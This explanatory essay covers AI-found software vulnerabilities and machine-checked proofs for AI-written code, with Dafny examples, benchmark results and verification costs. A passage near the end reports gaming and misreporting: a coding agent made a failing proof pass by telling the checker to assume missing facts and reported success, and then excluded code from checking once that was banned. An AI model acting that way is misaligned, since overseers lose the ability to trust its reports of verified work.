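Attackers can use similar models, and they have less work to do than defenders. They need one usable flaw, and they don't have to fix it, test the fix or persuade anyone to install it. FORGE's kernel research led to eight working demonstrations of full control, which shows that AI-assisted searches can find flaws serious enough for attackers to use.

Neglected software faces the largest change. A small C library with one part-time maintainer used to be weakly protected because few skilled people would spend weeks searching it for flaws. Quick automated searches remove that protection, while the maintainer still has only a few evenings a month for repairs. Google argued for leaving old code alone on the assumption that its vulnerabilities decline as people find and fix them. If people find flaws faster but don't fix them faster, the number of unfixed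 flaws that somebody knows about can grow even as the total falls.

Developers sometimes fix a security flaw in the version they are working on but never add the fix to the versions people use, which leaves those users exposed. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says these missing fixes were once very hard to find and are now very easy to find. The same search can help defenders list overdue updates and attackers choose targets.

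Secrecy is also less useful when vulnerabilities are easier to find. Projects often keep a vulnerability confidential until a patch is ready, assuming few others know of it. But the kernel team now receives duplicate reports daily, and Anthropic has marked 1,654 of its findings as duplicates. If two defenders can find the same flaw independently, an attacker probably can too. The kernel developer expects long periods of secrecy to disappear and advises users to update regularly instead of waiting for news of a particular CVE.

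He is optimistic about the longer term. He suspects that people now report bugs faster than programmers write them, in which case the flood of reports is partly a backlog that will eventually shrink. That depends on new code having fewer bugs than the old. A project can stop adding to its backlog by running the same search before each release, but it may never clear the backlog if it triples its output with agents and skips the search.

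In *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (2026), Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who now runs a company that secures AI-written code, says that nearly all the flaws leading models find belong to familiar types. He proposes rewriting the most important libraries in memory-safe languages, which would remove a whole type of flaw at once, instead of confirming and patching flaws one at a time. But he says his customers' problems increasingly come from missing context, such as a company's rules about which user may see which record.

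## 2025 to 2026: machine-checked proofs for generated code

A memory-safe language's compiler rejects code that breaks its rules, whoever wrote it. Formal verification extends this kind of check from memory safety to any property someone can state precisely. A programmer or an AI agent supplies a mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification, and a machine checks the proof. Unlike a test, the proof covers every input the specification allows, not just the ones somebody tried.

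In *LLM Assistance for Memory Safety*, a Microsoft Research project, Mohammed, Lal and colleagues (2025) had a language model add annotations to C programs, stating for example how many items an array holds. The compiler for Checked C, a safer dialect of C, guarantees memory safety even if an annotation is wrong, so nobody has to trust the model.

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) applied the same reasoning to whole programs. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argued that it doesn't matter if the model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. He expected writing the specification to become the hard part, and the results of 2026 largely support this expectation.

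### One small program, two specifications

Verification takes three steps:

1. A person or a model writes the specification. It usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy.
2. An agent writes the code and the proof. In Dafny, and in Verus, a tool for Rust, the proof consists mostly of hints inside the code, and an automatic solver works out the rest. In Lean, which mathematicians also use, the agent usually spells out more of the argument.
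3. A checker accepts or rejects the result. After a rejection, the agent reads the error and tries again.

This Dafny program should return the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0                                  // the list is not empty
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> m >= a[i]    // m is at least every item
{
  m := a[0];
  for i := 1 to |a|
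    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> m >= a[j]  // a hint for the solver
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
  }
  m := m + 1;                                       // wrong
}
```

For the list 3, 7, 5, the program returns 8. Dafny accepts the program because the specification only requires a result at least as large as every number in the list. The proof is valid, but the specification is too weak because it doesn't also require the result to be in the list.

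Adding a second postcondition, `ensures m in a`, fixes this. Dafny now rejects the program. Once the agent deletes the last line of code and adds `invariant m in a` as a hint, Dafny accepts it. Together, the two postconditions allow only one answer for each list, so a reader who has checked them doesn't need to read the loop.

Real specifications have the same two halves. *SWE-Proof*, by Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), includes a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that cut off part of a chart. The specification requires a frame that contains every point and has a point on each of its four sides. Without the second condition, a frame a thousand times too large would pass.

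### Success rates from 2025 to late 2026

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and, for most tasks, five attempts to write the code and the proof. The headline success rates of 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model in each language solved 67.5, 30.9 and 17.9 percent.

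A later result comes from Asymptotic, a company that makes a verifier for Rust. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 5.5 solved all 1,007 problems in a benchmark of competition programs, where each problem supplied the code and its specification and the model had to prove that they matched. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, the best model had proved 14 percent in a single attempt. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Asymptotic used Lean instead of Verus and allowed up to 40 submissions per theorem. But under the benchmark's own Verus rules, Opus 5.5 failed only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, which suggests that better models account for much of the gain.

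Agents still struggle to prove harder programs correct. *AutoSpec*, by Li and Wang (2026), tested agents on 159 Rust programs for tasks such as graph search and matrix algebra. Opus 5.5 proved 73 percent of them, but only half of the larger ones, and the next best model proved 19 percent. *Vero*, by Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), tested whether agents could write and prove whole repositories. The best agent proved 87 percent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. Many of the missing proofs needed facts about how the whole system behaves, which the agent never worked out.

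In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used the most realistic version of the task. Their system received only an English description and had to write the specification as well.

| Test | Given | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Bursuc and colleagues, Lean, 2025 | Specification | GPT-5 | 17.9% |
| Ye and colleagues, August 2026 | Specifications for a repository | GPT-5.5 | 63% |
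| Serbanuta and colleagues, October 2026 | Specification and code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% |
| Li and Wang, November 2026 | Specification and code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% |
| Vempaty and colleagues, November 2026 | English description | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% |

The 100 percent and 7.8 percent results come from the same benchmark, although Vempaty and colleagues used 687 of its problems and an older model. A newer model would presumably do better. Still, agents can now prove most short programs correct when given a good specification, but they are much less reliable at writing one.

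### Proofs of the wrong thing

A program can pass a checker with very little proved about it. Vempaty and colleagues also repeated an earlier method for generating verified Python, and Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs on one benchmark. Of those, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved that they would finish and not fail in certain ways, but not that they gave the right answer. The 99.1 percent figure therefore doesn't measure correctness. The model wasn't cheating by leaving postconditions out, because the example in its prompt had none either.

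Their own system rejects any proof that doesn't refer to a separately written specification, but 11 to 15 percent of its fully verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. The failures could come from weak specifications, faults in the translation to Rust, or faults in the tests, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8's patches for 500 real issues from Python projects. Of these, 85 percent passed the hidden tests. Other models then searched for inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the human fix. Only 58 percent of all the patches passed both checks, so nearly a third of those that had passed the hidden tests were suspect.

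When the agent received a correct formal specification, it resolved about 95 percent of the issues. Some of that gain came from learning which functions to change, which by itself raised the rate to 88 percent. When the agent had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one. Only 56 percent of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of the faulty ones described some functions correctly but left out others that the issue also required. An agent that overlooks part of a request will tend to omit it from both the code and the specification, so the proof succeeds even though the code is incomplete.

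How often a specification matches the intended meaning depends heavily on the task. The specification writer in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) matched it 97.4 percent of the time on 188 short, self-contained problems, but a bug report about a large project leaves much more of that meaning unstated.

One way to catch bad specifications is to translate them back into English. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) had one model describe a specification without seeing the original request, and another compare the description with the request. For example, a specification for sorting a list might require only that the output be in increasing order, which an empty list satisfies. The description wouldn't mention keeping the same items, so the comparison could reveal the omission. The method's average accuracy on good and bad specifications was 88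 to 93 percent, depending on the language, compared with 80 to 84 percent for a single model shown both the request and the specification. The method is useful for flagging possible errors, but too unreliable to be the only check.

Somebody has to decide what rules a program should follow before anyone can prove that it follows them. Mathematics avoids most of this difficulty. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had agreed on the theorem's one-line statement for centuries. A company's rules about who can see which invoice, by contrast, may exist only in employees' heads, contradict one another and change next month.

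### What verified code costs

Verified software existed before coding agents but has always been rare. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes this to the need to write proofs by hand, and notes that CompCert, a verified C compiler, has been in development for roughly 20 years. Flight control and rail systems use SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. In *AI Will Multiply Your Code Output. It Will Also Multiply Your Liability* (2026), AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, claims that AI is "very good" at converting existing code to SPARK and proving that it has no run-time errors, but gives no measurements.

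*The Prover Is the Judge*, by Philipp (2026) of the German security company secunet, describes a 77,700-line collection of encryption and networking software in SPARK, almost all of it written by agents. The checker confirmed 49,280 claims about the code. Two encryption schemes and a prototype of SSH, the standard for secure remote login, took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in model usage. For one of the schemes, Philipp compares six hours of supervision with the six weeks a junior developer needed for similar work. He estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, but calls this single comparison illustrative.

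Most of the collection also has a weaker guarantee than "verified" suggests. The proofs for the newer encryption schemes and the network protocols show that the code won't overflow or read outside an array, which is a little more than safe Rust offers, but not that it computes the right result. Only a few parts, such as the standard hash functions, have that stronger proof.

A compression library called lean-zip has a more ambitious proof. In *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, Liang (2026) counts about 660 Claude Code sessions over two months for the project. The library's main theorem states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. This would also be true of two functions that copy the data unchanged, so the theorem doesn't show that the library compresses anything or produces files that other programs can open. The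 code also passed the test suite of zlib, the C library it replaces (Lean, 2026).

Machine-checked proofs for generated code have only begun to reach production. Serbanuta and colleagues say that Asymptotic has used its verifier on Rust packages for the Solana blockchain since June 2026, but their benchmark figures don't cover that work.

### What people would still have to read and trust

Proof could let people read the specification instead of the code, but that may not save much time. In the benchmark by Li and Wang, the average program has 171 lines of Rust and its specification has 87 lines of Lean. For programs that handle tensors, the multidimensional arrays used in machine learning, the specification is nearly twice as long as the code. One advantage of a specification is that it can stay the same while agents rewrite the program.

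Readers of a specification also have to notice what it omits. In secunet's SSH prototype, an agent swapped two of the values from which the program derives its encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because no specification covered the order of those values. Philipp found the error by testing the prototype with OpenSSH, an independent program. The connection seemed to work until the first encrypted message, which OpenSSH couldn't read.

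Agents may also make a proof easier by changing what has to be proved. When an early proof failed, secunet's agent set the checker to assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from checking instead. Serbanuta and colleagues guard against this by rejecting any proof that changes the theorem or adds assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones.

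Proof checkers are software too, and can have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug that made Lean show a bogus short proof of the theorem as correct. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. Independent programmers have written several versions of Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, so a team can run an important proof through more than one.

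A proof of source code also doesn't cover errors that the compiler introduces or the unproved software around it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) examined encryption libraries that projects at Google and Signal use. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, he found 13 problems, nine in code outside the verified part and four in the specifications and proofs.

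The model of the environment can also be wrong. Li and Wang treat most whole numbers as unlimited in size, which makes proofs easier. An agent can then prove that `(x + y) / 2` gives the average of two numbers, though in a real 32-bit program the sum may overflow. A proof about the uutils `install` command could succeed if its model of the disk left out other users, even though the attacker could still swap the file.

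Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that proof can catch flaws that tests and reviewers miss, such as encryption code whose timing leaks a key. Proof can catch a timing leak if someone specifies the timing and the compiler preserves it. Philipp had no such proof and relied on measurements.

Proof is most attractive where a short rule governs a lot of code, for example that no customer can open another customer's order. Amazon's engineers proved properties of a small model of Cedar, the company's language for access rules. They wrote the production version in ordinary Rust and compared the two on millions of generated inputs. They did not prove the Rust code correct, so users rely on testing for evidence that it matches the model.
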